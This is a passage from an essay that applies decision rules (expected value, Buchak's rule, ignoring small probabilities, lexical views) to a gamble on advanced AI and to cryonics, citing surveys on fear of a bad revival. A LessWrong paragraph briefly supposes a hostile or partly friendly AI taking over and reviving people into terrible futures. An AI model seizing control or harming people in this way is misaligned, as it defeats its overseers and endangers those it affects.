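Beckstead and Thomas argue that the problem extends beyond the proposals made so far. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the possible years by ten and only slightly lowers the chance of getting them. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

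There are three ways to respond. A *reckless* rule favors the final ticket because its payoff is so large. A *timid* rule rejects one of the trades, even though it offers ten times as much for almost no extra risk. The third is to deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas don't examine this third response in depth, but they aren't inclined to accept it.

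The example also works in reverse. Suppose a person starts with less than one chance in 10²¹ of suffering for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years. Each trade cuts the suffering to a tenth but makes it very slightly more likely. Every trade looks like an improvement, but together they replace a danger that would almost surely never have come with a certain year of suffering. A reckless rule recommends the whole series, while a timid rule at some point refuses to cut the suffering to a tenth because doing so would make it very slightly more likely.

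Expected value with no limit on k is reckless, as is Buchak's rule. Limiting badness or ignoring small probabilities makes a rule timid. A lexical view treats extreme suffering as if it were infinitely bad, which Beckstead and Thomas would regard as a further kind of obsession. They also show that reckless rules lead to a similar result whenever an infinite payoff is possible. A person who follows a reckless rule would give up any finite good to avoid the slightest chance of suffering forever.

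The next table applies the rules to three versions of the AI gamble. All three again assume a 20% risk of death and no discount. They also assume that ordinary life carries no risk of the terrible outcome.

| Rule | w of 0.3%, k of 100 | w of 0.3%, k of 1,000 | w of one in a million, k of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Take it | Refuse | Refuse |
| Buchak's rule, probabilities squared | Take it, narrowly | Refuse | Refuse |
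| Ignore anything below one in 10,000 | Take it | Refuse | Take it |
| No k above 1,000 | Take it | Refuse | Take it |
| No gain outweighs extreme suffering | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

All the rules except the lexical view agree in the first two cases, where w is in the range that people can reasonably argue about. The rules disagree in the third case, which resembles Pascal's mugging. People should trust their answer least when it depends on a case like that, because it then depends on which awkward result they happen to prefer.

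Even in the ordinary cases, nobody knows w precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among the four main challenges to expected utility theory, along with unbounded value, incommensurable goods and risk aversion. One modest precaution is to check whether the answer stays the same across the plausible range of w. With a 20% risk of death and no discount, the gamble is better than ordinary mortality at every w from 0.01% to 2% if k is below about 37, and worse at every w in that range if k is above about 7,700. Between those values of k, the answer depends on the person's guess about w.

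### Cryonics and the fear of a bad revival

A few thousand people have already faced a similar choice with cryonics, the practice of preserving people's bodies or brains at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In *Cryonics*, Story (2022) gives the basic argument for it, which is that it might not work, but you have nothing to lose. Like Bostrom's go/no-go model, this argument treats death as the worst outcome. Story discusses what he calls the trap objection, that a revived person could be stuck in a future they would never have chosen.

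The rules lead to very different choices about cryonics. Cryonics takes no years from anyone's life, so apart from the money saved, refusing it is worth zero. Suppose the chance of a good revival is 1% and the chance of a terrible one is one in 20,000. Preservation then has positive expected value as long as k is below 200. Squaring the probabilities lowers that limit to about 1, because it cuts the weight of the good revival from 1% to 0.01% and doubles the weight of the terrible one. A person who ignored probabilities below one in 10,000 would choose preservation whatever k was, and a person with a lexical view would always refuse it. Someone with a k of 20 who followed the squared rule should take the AI gamble at a w of 0.3% but refuse cryonics, even though its terrible outcome is 60 times less likely.

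Some people refuse preservation for this reason. The *acx 2021 survey* asked readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten for their strongest reason against it. Of the 2,241 who answered, 15.4% chose the fear of being revived in an unfavorable condition, the third most common answer after lack of scientific evidence (32.1%) and price (24.4%). When respondents could choose several strong reasons, 58% included this fear. The median estimate of the chance that an average person preserved today would be revived was 1%.

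The respondents were readers of one blog, answering someone who openly favors cryonics. Their answers may also reflect more than a judgment about the future. People who feared a bad revival said they would be much more interested in cryonics if their closest friends or family signed up. The survey's author suspects that some of them are really afraid of doing something strange on their own, but they may also reasonably expect a better life after revival among people they love. According to *interest in biostasis much more than you wanted to know*, a summary of the same survey, those whose main worry was a bad revival were less interested in cryonics than those who worried most about the price.

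*Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) covered 1,478 people recruited through Craigslist. Forty-four percent said they would be significantly more likely to sign up if they could specify the conditions for their revival, while 37% chose cutting the price to that of a cremation. Twenty-eight percent feared that cryonics would "hurt or be traumatic", though some may have been thinking of the preservation procedure. The researchers work for a foundation that promotes cryonics, and stated interest is a poor guide to behavior. Six percent of respondents intended to be preserved, but only about 3,100 living people had made arrangements.

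The Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We've Learned About Cryonicists* describes a 2022 survey of 244 people involved in cryonics. Many saw cryonics as a rational wager, and respondents also ranked advanced AI among the greatest threats to the future. Evidently a person can expect danger from AI and still think the wager worthwhile, but people who don't think it worthwhile would be less likely to be in the sample.

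In the LessWrong discussion *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, someone proposed an agreement that might remove the chance of a bad revival while keeping the chance of a good one. The cryonics organization would end the preservation in circumstances the person had specified, such as the approach of a hostile AI or a dictator's army. Others replied that a sudden takeover would leave no time to do this, that the law might change to forbid it, and that whoever ran the worst futures wouldn't care about anyone's instructions. One participant preferred a request to delay revival until conditions improved.

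Another participant at first thought the idea of being revived into a terrible future was absurd, because an indifferent AI would have no reason to revive anyone. They changed their mind after others mentioned dictators, the human desire to punish, and AI that its makers had only partly succeeded in making friendly. But the participant still didn't know how likely such a future was, and didn't think it was a reason for everyone to avoid cryonics.

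### Why none of this is a reason to end one's life

Nothing in these comparisons is a reason for anyone to end their life. They are about which course of AI development a person has reason to favor, and they count the years people have now as worth having. The chance that any one person will meet a fate worse than death because of AI is small, researchers' estimates of it differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and it will change as people learn more and as governments and developers act. A frightening guess about the future doesn't cancel the value of a person's present life, with the people in it and the things they still care about. Fear and low mood can make unlikely dangers seem certain. Anyone who feels distressed by these ideas, or is thinking about suicide, should talk to someone they trust or contact a local crisis line, and should call the emergency services if they are in immediate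 danger.
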